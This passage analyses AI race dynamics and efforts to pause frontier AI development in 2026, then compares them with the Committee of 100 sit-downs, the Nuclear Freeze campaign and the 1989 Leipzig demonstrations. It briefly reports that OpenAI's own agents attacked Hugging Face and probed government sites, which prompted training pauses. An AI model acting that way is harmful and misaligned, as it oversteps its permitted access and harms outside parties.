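The danger usually rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. For example, if enmity (e) falls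 from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster among five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

With three such teams, each has a 22 per cent chance of building a successful AI itself, compared with 33 per cent if all three took every precaution. Yet no team would keep taking every precaution, because it would gain more than it lost by cutting its own safety slightly. The teams in this version of the race are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other would not be enough to keep them all taking full precautions.

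The model omits much that matters to a pause, since its teams cannot stop, negotiate or inspect each other, and they all agree on how dangerous a given level of safety is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge or make agreements to avoid the result. They also note a problem with their finding about information, which is that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement needs. Pachocki faced the same trade-off when he published OpenAI's perplexity figures. He accepted that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. When enmity is at its highest in the model, such information makes the race more dangerous, but publishing it may be worth the risk if it leads to a limit that others can check.

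### From one rival to several

An assurance problem is also harder to solve with more companies. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a company with one rival does better to stop if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to stop. Suppose instead that it has several rivals, and that any one of them could spoil the pause for everybody by continuing to race. If each rival independently stops with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them stop is 0.73 with three rivals, which is above the two-thirds threshold, but only 0.59 with five. A company with five rivals could therefore think each of them 90 per cent likely to stop and still do better to race. It would do better to stop only if it thought each of them more than 92 per cent likely to do so.

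The calculation probably overstates the problem. The companies watch each other and answer to some of the same governments, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If they all made the same decision, the chance that everyone stops would be 0.9 however many there were. A single holdout might not undermine the pause if it were years behind the others. Still, the example shows why adding companies to an agreement can make a full pause less likely, even when each new company would probably keep its word.

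### Could five people settle it?

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that coordinating a pause is as hard as people say. She points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all warn of an enormous danger and race anyway, are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She asks whether anyone thinks a pause wouldn't happen if the four of them talked and decided on it together. She accepts that they would also need the leader of China, but asks what exactly the problem with him is.

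Grace explains this impatience in her 2022 essay. She argues that people coordinate on a vast scale without treaties when nobody wants the alternative. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example. If powerful AI would be a disaster for whoever built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop people from building it. She also argues that if the United States would restrain AI if it did not fear China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

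Grace even doubts that a company should race when its opponent does. In one of her models, AI without adequate safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts all its effort into speed. A developer that puts all its effort into safety cannot win, but half of its safety work also benefits the opponent's AI. With the other values Grace chose, focusing entirely on safety is still the developer's best option. She warns that the model is flawed and sensitive to its numbers, but it does show that a rival's plan to build AI anyway is not by itself a reason to build it faster.

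Amodei's essay partly tested Grace's argument. The four men she named took only part of a Saturday to agree publicly, so getting them to speak together was as easy as she supposed. But they agreed that the pace should be slower without saying how much slower. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts them with the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to restrain research on DNA. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but commercial rivals rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

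Amodei wants the outside evaluators to check that companies keep their commitments, which is harder than it sounds in Grace's question. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development, so the definition has to be broad. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then a company could not use its spare computing power on safety. A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would also be hard to define. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic closer to any limit than it is, as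 Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

One way round this is to monitor the hardware instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants a ban. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than some well-known models of 2025 needed, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of the leading AI chips, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Monitoring chips is practical because advanced training needs thousands of expensive ones, and few companies can make them. But monitoring them reveals little about better algorithms,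 so the treaty would also have to restrict research.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures support the companies' claim that a lone pause would not stop the race, though even six months could be useful to people working on safety.

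### Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September plan. President Trump answered that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China get ahead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Asking China to agree to a slower race while trying to keep it behind does nothing to reduce what the race model calls enmity.

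The two governments nevertheless began to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In his sequel at the end of November, Amodei credited the White House with the hotline and with encouraging further cooperation, but did not mention any limit on training. He also welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with American companies, for supporting steps like embedded evaluators.

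A hotline falls far short of a pause, but Amodei had never expected to begin with a pause. He ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing of models and then by a speed limit on AI that improves itself. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* lists a limit on the overall pace of development, or a full pause, as the hardest, and also reports his comparison with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. He argues for the speed limit on the grounds that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That makes it easier to risk an agreement with a partner who might cheat.

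Waiting for that kind of agreement may make a pause harder to achieve. MichaelDickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that more capable AI will help small groups do research in secret and will be worth more money, which will make companies less willing to stop. But he adds that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger could make a pause much easier.

### Who gains from having no choice

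A company leader who says he would stop if he could gets some credit for wanting to stop while still keeping all the revenue from continuing. When Amodei and other leaders signed the employees' statement in July, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him alongside critics who suspect that leading companies want rules to keep smaller ones out, though the article calls this an accusation, not a proven motive. Amodei's September essay came two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst, told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety, and that the essay strengthened that credibility.

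These motives would explain a statement that requires no sacrifice, but they don't prove that the speaker is insincere, because someone who believed that a lone pause was futile would say the same thing. What a company gives up is better evidence of whether it is sincere, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave something up without waiting for the other.

### What happened when one company slowed down

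OpenAI was the first to pause, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that it paused parts of its work on frontier models in August. For two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It launched GPT-6 Astra early in September, and Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI paused training of its latest models again later that month, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

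In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would then pause too. The Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 was an occasion for a similar response, and Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. But it had just found less serious incidents of its own, so it may have been reacting to those rather than following OpenAI.

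In the autumn, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models' capabilities to projects such as alignment, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

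Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. It also says Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one day's price in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

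Gangwar asked whether anyone else would slow down, and by 3 December no rival appears to have announced a matching delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's sequel. Those releases cannot show that Google sped up to take advantage of Anthropic's delay, because Anthropic did not announce it until 30 November, when much of the six weeks had passed. A company that wants its pause to reassure its rivals has to tell them about it, preferably when the pause starts.

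Rivals did follow Anthropic's earlier step. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators on the same day that Amodei did, although Mowshowitz says neither company has given them the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei believes competition for staff helps such practices spread. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If so, a company's example can change what its rivals do, at least when the practice requires little of them, and admitting a few evaluators requires far less of OpenAI than giving up six weeks of training would.

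For more expensive measures, Amodei now wants Congress to bind all the companies at once. He proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can be used to help build its successor. Representative Greg Casar thinks this is far too weak and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would regulate it.

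Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. This condition does not depend on what its rivals do, unlike the one in its statement about pausing.

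## Sit-downs and marches against the nuclear arms race, 1961 and 1982

The nuclear arms race, which led to the missile treaties that Amodei cites, also prompted protests. In 1961 thousands of people in Britain sat down outside the Ministry of Defence to stop the arms race after enough others had promised to join them, almost exactly as the claim about AI describes. Twenty years later, an American campaign that demanded a "nuclear freeze" from both superpowers drew far bigger crowds.

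### Russell's case for breaking the law

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. Its first president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, grew impatient with its lawful marches. In October 1960 he resigned to lead the Committee of 100, a group willing to break the law nonviolently, according to McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off*. Its hundred founding members included the playwrights John Osborne and Arnold Wesker.

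The day before the first sit-down, Russell (1961) gave two reasons in *Civil disobedience* for the new tactic. Newspapers were growing used to CND's activities but were sure to report people breaking the law. He also wanted to correct the widespread feeling that individuals can do nothing against governments, which he called "a complete mistake". He argued that if everyone who disapproved of nuclear policy joined in mass disobedience, they could make the policy impossible to carry out.

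The second argument is about what a whole group could do. Russell then told each reader that by joining he would be "doing something important", which doesn't follow if the reader expects only a few hundred others to join. The reader would also need some reason to believe that the rest of the group would come.

Other members had a more forceful plan. If thousands of people broke the law and refused to pay their fines, they thought, the prisons would run out of room and the government would have to respond to their demands. *Fill the jails* (Carroll, 2011), a thesis based on interviews with 24 of them, takes its title from this idea. Some went further and, according to the British pacifist paper Peace News, expected ever larger demonstrations to end in a mass uprising, while Russell mainly wanted publicity and pressure on the government. They could therefore see a sit-in as a failure even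 if Russell considered it a success.

### Two thousand pledges

The Committee decided not to hold a demonstration unless at least 2,000 people had pledged to take part. Several organisers doubted they would get that many, according to Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2016). By 21 January 1961, four weeks before the planned date, they had 500 pledges and were talking of calling off the demonstration. Three weeks later they had 2,000.

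The sit-down pledge was conditional, with a fixed date and a target that people could imagine reaching. The pledge to march in Washington has no fixed date, and its target is harder to imagine reaching. The risk of cancellation may also have helped the sit-down, because anyone hesitating in early February could see that a few hundred signatures might decide whether it happened.

On 18 February the crowd marched to Whitehall and sat down outside the ministry for almost three hours, and police arrested nobody. Russell, aged 88, sat with them. He had stuck a notice on the door demanding that Britain disarm. The government asked the fire brigade to turn its hoses on the crowd, but the brigade refused, according to the passage of Russell's autobiography reproduced in *英国国防省前での座り込みデモ(1961年2月18日)*.

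Past Tense puts the number who sat down at over 2,000, with another 3,000 to 4,000 supporting them. The Committee claimed over 5,000 participants in a letter sent four days later, catalogued in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 59675* (2014). Even on the lower figure, at least as many people sat down as had pledged. We can't tell whether they were the same people, but turnout was higher relative to pledges than in the Free State Project, where most signers never moved.

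Members of the Committee knew the reasoning behind such a pledge. *Disobedience and the New Pacifism* (Walter, 1962) quotes the writer Alex Comfort, who argued soon after the Second World War that ordinary men would defy conscription if they knew that others would support them, which is an assurance problem. It also quotes Henry David Thoreau's complaint about Americans who opposed slavery but waited for other people to end it, which sounds more like free riding. A pledge helps people who would act if they were sure of support, but it does little to move people who are waiting for others to act for them.

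### Turnout and arrests after February

Turnout at the second sit-down, on 29 April, was about half of February's, even though the first had shown that thousands would come, that the press would be fairly kind and that the police might leave everyone alone. Russell had told the Committee that it could "sweep forward in a great mass movement", in a letter recorded in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 126970* (2015). Police stopped the crowd from reaching Parliament Square and arrested 826 people who sat down in Whitehall. Some refused to pay their fines, including Wesker, who was fined £1, according to Press' *826 Anti-nuclear Zealots Arrested* (1961), a report in a New Zealand newspaper.

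Russell missed the April sit-down because he had shingles, and the arrival of a ship serving American nuclear submarines had given the February sit-down an occasion that the April one lacked. These differences may be enough to explain the fall in turnout. But if doubt about success had been the main thing keeping sympathisers at home, more of them should have come after a success.

The organisers of the 29 April sit-down had plenty of sympathisers to draw on. Between 40,000 and 50,000 people had taken part in CND's lawful Easter march earlier that month, according to Nehring, a historian of the British and West German movements. That was about 50 or 60 times the number arrested at the sit-down.

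| Sit-down | Estimated turnout | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehall, 18 February 1961 | 2,000 to more than 5,000 | None |
| Whitehall, 29 April 1961 | About half of February's | 826 |
| Trafalgar Square, 17 September 1961 | 12,000 to 15,000 | More than 1,300 |
| Seven places, 9 December 1961 | About 4,000 | About 800 |
| Central London, March 1962 | At least 1,172 | 1,172 |
| Air Ministry, 9 September 1962 | Cancelled for lack of pledges | None |

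The biggest demonstration came when taking part had become more dangerous. Before the September sit-down, magistrates summoned members of the Committee under a law of 1361 and told them to promise good behaviour. Peace News says 35 refused and went to prison, while Satyagraha Foundation's *The Committee of 100* says 32 refused. Russell, aged 89, served seven days. The government also banned the gathering in Trafalgar Square. Between 12,000 and 15,000 people came anyway, and police arrested more than 1,300 of them. Police arrested another 351 people the same day at Holy Loch, the Scottish base for American submarines carrying Polaris nuclear missiles.

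In a statement reproduced by Lehman College, Russell had warned that closing the lawful outlets would drive hesitant people to civil disobedience. Jailing an elderly philosopher probably did make some people feel they ought to be there, which raises S, the value of acting whatever happens. World events were also more alarming than in spring. East Germany had begun to build the Berlin Wall in August, and CND's own history describes greatly heightened tension. The numbers rose when people were frightened, as PauseAI's sign-ups did in 2026, even though the Committee had won nothing from the government.

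### Wethersfield

The Committee called for 50,000 people to protest at air bases and in city centres on 9 December. At Wethersfield in Essex, the protesters planned to walk onto the base and stop aircraft from taking off. This plan came much closer to obstructing the arms race than a sit-down in Whitehall, and the government treated it as far more serious. On 8 December, police arrested all six of the Committee's staff and charged them with conspiracy under the Official Secrets Act. The attorney general announced that anyone who went to Wethersfield might face charges under the same law.

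A few hundred people went to Wethersfield, and about 4,000 demonstrated across the country. That was roughly as many as the Committee had claimed in February, but it was 8 per cent of the 50,000 it had now asked for, and many members regarded the day as a failure. The higher target had made a turnout the Committee would once have celebrated look like evidence that the movement was fading. The art critic Herbert Read resigned, calling the action strategically foolish.

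Peace News attributes the low turnout partly to the threat of prosecution. It was also harder to get to a base in the Essex countryside in December than to Trafalgar Square, and the people who would have organised transport were in custody. In February 1962 a court sentenced five of the six to 18 months in prison and Helen Allegranza, the welfare secretary, to 12. The next month 1,172 people sat down in central London in protest at the sentences, and police arrested them all. That was only slightly fewer arrests than in September, although hopes of a great mass movement had largely gone. People in London could still expect an ordinary charge. It seems likely that the penalties kept people away from Wethersfield more than any new doubt about whether sit-downs worked.

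The Committee called off its next sit-down, planned for 9 September 1962 outside the Air Ministry, because it doubted that enough people would come. Russell wanted 7,000, and pledges fell far short. The sit-down might have gone ahead under the Committee's old minimum of 2,000, since pledges could have passed that number and still been far below 7,000.

The authorities also countered the plan to fill the jails by imprisoning a few organisers for a long time and mostly fining everyone else. When Russell insisted that he was as guilty as the six, they declined to prosecute him. Arrests in Britain never reached the scale that Reichstadter admires in the Birmingham campaign.

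The sit-downs also failed to win over the public. Support for giving up British nuclear weapons unilaterally fell while the Committee was most active. Some voters may have disliked the law-breaking, but the Soviet Union also resumed nuclear tests in September 1961, which would have made disarming alone look riskier whatever the Committee did.

### The Freeze

Even if the Committee had succeeded completely, the United States and the Soviet Union would have kept their arsenals. A British sympathiser could reasonably ask what difference success would make to the danger of war. Russell argued that American bases made Britain a target, so British people would at least be safer without the bases.

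In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a proposal that avoided this difficulty. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed to deliver them, so neither would have to go first. She also argued that a complete halt would be easier to check than the partial limits of earlier treaties, because any new missile would be a violation.

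The demand for a mutual freeze answered the objection that a country that disarms alone falls behind. Trazzi's marchers make the same kind of demand of the AI companies. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, reports that 77 per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze, with little difference by age, sex, income or education, but that the typical American did not support a unilateral one.

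The demand for a freeze still left room to doubt that the campaign would work. American campaigners could pressure only their own government. Soviet leaders spoke in favour of a freeze, but this required little of them while the American government refused one. President Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, particularly in Europe, where the Soviet Union had deployed a new generation of missiles and the Western alliance had not yet deployed its own in response. A simultaneous stop looks less fair to whichever side believes it is behind. Amodei has a similar worry about China.

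The campaign began with votes that required very little of people. In March 1982 more than 150 town meetings in Vermont backed the Freeze. That autumn ten states put it on the ballot, and it won in all but Arizona. These votes were advisory. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984 against an opponent who supported the Freeze.

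On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between half a million and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. Two days later, protesters sat down outside the United Nations missions of five nuclear powers, and police arrested about 1,700 of them. Most Americans agreed with the marchers' demand, and the march had just shown the movement's strength, but few people joined the sit-down. Even on the lowest estimate of the march, there was fewer than one arrest for every 250 marchers.

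### Why frightened people did nothing

Psychologists in the 1980s asked Americans about their fear of nuclear war. According to Fiske, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at a third on average. About 70 per cent of Americans thought their own chances of surviving it were poor. Yet most people did not join organisations, give money, write to politicians or even sign petitions.

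Fiske found no evidence that ordinary people expected their actions to have any effect. She also offers a more ordinary explanation, that most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, whatever the issue. This may explain their inaction on nuclear war without any appeal to despair.

Activists differed from other people partly in how often they thought about nuclear war, in many cases for several minutes a day, and partly in believing that it was preventable and that citizens working together could influence the government. One study in Fiske's review found that intending to act was associated with believing both that political action works and that one is personally capable of it.

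The psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983) tested these beliefs most directly in *The Threat of Nuclear War*. In Chicago, they asked people how likely nuclear war was, whether it could be prevented or survived, and who was responsible for it. Respondents put the chance of war at about one half. Antinuclear activists, who lobbied politicians, thought war could be prevented but not survived. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought the opposite. Both groups considered war fairly likely, so their estimates of the danger can't explain why they acted differently, but their beliefs about what would work easily can.

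Fear predicted activism less reliably than perceived efficacy did. Activists reported more worry than other people in only some of the studies, but high perceived efficacy turned up repeatedly. This comparison draws on many small studies that asked different questions, so it is weaker evidence than measuring both in the same large sample would provide. Fear and efficacy are also hard to separate. Some people in one survey believed that war was quite possible but could not be prevented, and they reported little anxiety. They may have stopped worrying because they thought there was nothing they could do.

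The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone who campaigns for a year among admiring friends may come to believe that campaigning works. Activists also tended to take part in other political causes and to feel in control of their lives generally, so some of their confidence probably came before any judgement about nuclear weapons. The abstract of *People's reactions to nuclear war*, a later article on the same research, warns that psychologists active on nuclear issues might wrongly assume that others shared their views.

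The television film *The Day After*, which an American network broadcast in November 1983, provided something closer to an experiment. It showed a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Viewers became more pessimistic about survival, and some became more worried, but their perceived efficacy and their opinions on policy did not change. Congress and the White House did not receive a flood of letters, though some people called an antinuclear telephone line or contacted campaign groups, mostly for information. This is consistent with the idea that fear without perceived efficacy seldom leads to action. However, the effect on people's thoughts faded within weeks, so the film may have frightened them too briefly to make them act.

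Alarming news did bring volunteers to PauseAI in 2026, perhaps because real events are stronger evidence of danger than a drama. Fear may have helped the Freeze in the same way. Powell's master's thesis on nuclear culture cites survey data in which Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982, the year of the New York march and the state ballots.

### Did the protests bring about the treaties?

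Neither campaign got what it demanded. Britain kept its nuclear weapons, and the superpowers never adopted the Freeze. But governments signed arms control treaties in 1963 and 1987, and the historian Lawrence Wittner argues in his three-volume history, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, that antinuclear movements deserve much of the credit.

The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Wittner argues that years of protest about radioactive fallout had made testing politically damaging, and that this helped persuade the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to suspend tests between 1958 and 1961. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found an American group against testing, later carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

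Both leaders had strong motives of their own for a test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war, and a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. The two sides had also disagreed for years about inspections, and they avoided the issue by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty's terms are not clear evidence of public pressure. They ended the fallout that people feared and let the arms race continue underground, but tests in the open air were also the easiest to detect from a distance, so governments that cared nothing for public opinion might have chosen the same terms.

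The Committee of 100 deserves little of the credit for the test ban. Its mass sit-downs were over by the end of 1962, and it had demanded something else. If protest contributed to the ban, it was probably mostly through the broader and mainly lawful campaign about fallout.

In 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had first proposed removing the main weapons in this class from both sides in November 1981, weeks after huge demonstrations in western Europe against the planned arrival of new American missiles. Wittner sees the proposal as a response to the protests. Some American officials liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and thought a refusal would quieten the protesters and let deployment go ahead. The Soviet Union refused, and the missiles began to arrive in November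 1983.

The terms were therefore available for six years before anyone accepted them. The most important change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev came to power in 1985, inherited a weak economy and wanted to reduce military spending. Early in 1987 he stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on limits to American defences in space. Reagan had long been horrified by nuclear war and wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had absorbed ideas from the Western peace movement, and that Reagan softened his language about nuclear war under pressure from the Freeze. Both claims are plausible, but they imply that protest was one influence among several on two men who were already inclined to agree.

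Supporters of Reagan's policy draw nearly the opposite lesson, that Moscow gave up its missiles only because the West had deployed its own. On that view, if the European protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, there would have been no treaty, because Washington would have had nothing to trade. This argument is weaker if Gorbachev mainly wanted to end an arms race his country could not afford than if he was bargaining hard. The treaty's terms suggest that ending the arms race was his main aim, since he agreed to destroy about twice as many missiles as the Americans did.

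## The Leipzig demonstrations of 1989

Bertrand Russell hoped that the Committee of 100 would grow into a mass movement, but its sit-downs faded within two years. In Leipzig, in the autumn of 1989, a small, illegal protest grew into a mass movement in nine weeks. Leipzig was a city of about 530,000 people in communist East Germany, where there had been hardly any open protest since 1953.

People had met on Mondays since 1982 to pray for peace in Leipzig's St Nicholas Church. On 4 September 1989 a few came out of the service with banners, one of which called for "an open country with free people". About 1,200 people gathered, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). The police held back because of the city's trade fair. A week later they arrested 120 people in the churchyard, and many activists received prison sentences of several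 months, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *First Monday demonstration on the city ring*, but the crowds kept growing.

| Monday | Estimated turnout | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Police avoid violence during the trade fair |
| 18 September | 3,000 | Police cordon outside the church |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 | First march on the ring road, which takes the police by surprise |
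| 2 October | 20,000 to 25,000 | Five days before the state's 40th anniversary |
| 9 October | 70,000 to 166,000 | Armed forces withdraw |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Erich Honecker, the country's leader, falls two days later |
| 23 October | 250,000 to 320,000 | Marchers object to his successor, Egon Krenz |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | The Berlin Wall opens three days later |

The higher figures for 25 September and 2 October come from Schindelbeck's German essay *Jeder bringt noch einen mit* ("Everyone brings one more"). The range for 9 October is much wider. Most histories give 70,000, which Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traced to four opposition members in a parish office. Journalists in Berlin had telephoned for a figure. One of the four said 50,000, another said 90,000, and they settled on a number in between. Opp and a colleague later used photographs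 to work out where the crowd had stood, measured the area at 41,500 square metres, and assumed three or four people per square metre, which gives between 124,500 and 166,000 people.

On later Mondays the activists cycled out to meet the march and guessed its size again, and their contact in Berlin told them there had to be more people than the week before. The usual figures were therefore almost certain to rise. The growth up to 9 October is too large to be an artefact, but how much the crowd grew in the following week can't be determined from these numbers.

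### What people knew on 9 October

People in Leipzig who were thinking of marching on 9 October had good reason to expect a large crowd, because at least 20,000 people had come the Monday before. They also had good reason to fear a violent response. The police had used force against protesters around East Germany's anniversary on 7 October, and the Chinese army had killed demonstrators in Beijing in June. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* describes widespread fear of a response "on the Chinese model".

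Schneider (1990), in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, recalls the warnings that day. Factories told their workers to keep out of the centre after four o'clock, mothers were told to collect their children from nurseries by three, and students who took part risked expulsion. Rumours spread of gunmen on the roofs. Hospitals set up emergency beds and had thousands of extra units of blood ready. Schneider says it is unclear whether anybody gave a special order to shoot in Leipzig, but the forces were under a standing order from Honecker to prevent "riots" from the start.

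Six well-known local men, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three party secretaries, issued an appeal for calm, which worshippers in four churches heard before the march. The appeal may have reassured people that part of the local leadership wanted to avoid bloodshed. But about 8,000 police, soldiers and militia were waiting. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *6.35 p.m.: The regime is forced to retreat*, the police chief suggested withdrawing when he saw the size of the crowd. Honecker could not be reached by telephone, so the acting local party secretary cancelled the operation himself.

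bpb's *Montagsdemonstrationen 1989*, from Germany's federal agency for civic education, treats 9 October as the point at which the revolution became irreversible, because the expected force never came. The retreat made the next march look much safer. It also showed that the state would give way to a crowd. Both changes would bring more people out, so the larger crowds of late October cannot tell us whether fear or doubt about success had kept those people at home before.

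### Kuran: opposition that nobody could see

The collapse of communism in eastern Europe surprised governments, protesters and foreign experts alike. Earlier in 1989, the economist Timur Kuran had published a theory of such surprises in *Sparks and prairie fires*. It argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A government that seems unshakeable may then lose its support after a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition, even if the event that caused the rise was trivial. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applies the theory to eastern Europe, where fear of punishment sustained a pluralistic ignorance in which people who hid their views misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

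Like Mark Granovetter, Kuran gives each person a threshold, but he also explains where it comes from. A person weighs the danger of open opposition, which shrinks as more people join, against the strain of pretending to support a government she despises. Suppose she rates the danger at 10 if nobody else has joined, and 1 lower for every tenth of the population that has. If she rates the strain at 3, she will join once seven-tenths of the population have. If she then learns that officials have falsified an election, as East German activists discovered in May 1989, and the strain rises to 8, her threshold drops to two-tenths.

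The day after the election she still goes to work and says nothing, so nobody can see the change. Similar changes in thousands of other people would also go unnoticed. A protest that would have drawn no support in April could then set off a cascade in September, although the country looks the same.

The theory explains why prediction failed, but for the same reason it is hard to test. Someone can explain any revolution afterward by saying that people's thresholds must have been low enough, and any failure by saying that they must have been too high. Kuran's account also gives a reason to treat participants' later statements with care. According to a summary of *Now out of Never*, people who join late tend to present themselves as long-standing opponents. This makes a movement seem to have had more support at the start than it did.

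### Lohmann: turnout as information

In Kuran's theory, people find it safer to express what they already think as a crowd grows. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argues that a growing crowd can also change what they think. Her paper *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991, and treats them as a cascade of information that revealed hidden facts about the regime. An East German knew how badly officials had treated her family, but could not easily find out whether other families had fared as badly. The number of people willing to march gave her some evidence.

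On this account, people consider who is marching as well as how many. They expect committed activists to march whatever happens, so an activist's presence gives them little information. They learn more when people with moderate views turn up, and when the crowd is larger than they expected. For example, suppose everyone knows of 1,000 activists who never miss a march. People would learn nothing from a crowd of 1,000, but from a crowd of 5,000 they would learn that 4,000 others were willing to march. By the same reasoning, a movement can collapse after an enormous march if people had expected an even bigger one.

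Some descriptions of 9 October fit this well. The German broadcaster DW mentions teenagers, families, workers and retired people in the crowd. The city's tourist site, leipzig.travel, argues that the security forces could not carry out their plan because they faced broad sections of the population and not just a few "ringleaders". The theory would also explain why the supporter who appealed to AI company employees before the July 2026 march told them their presence would carry special weight. The public would probably learn less from another arrest of Guido Reichstadter, who has protested over several causes, than from an engineer protesting for the first time.

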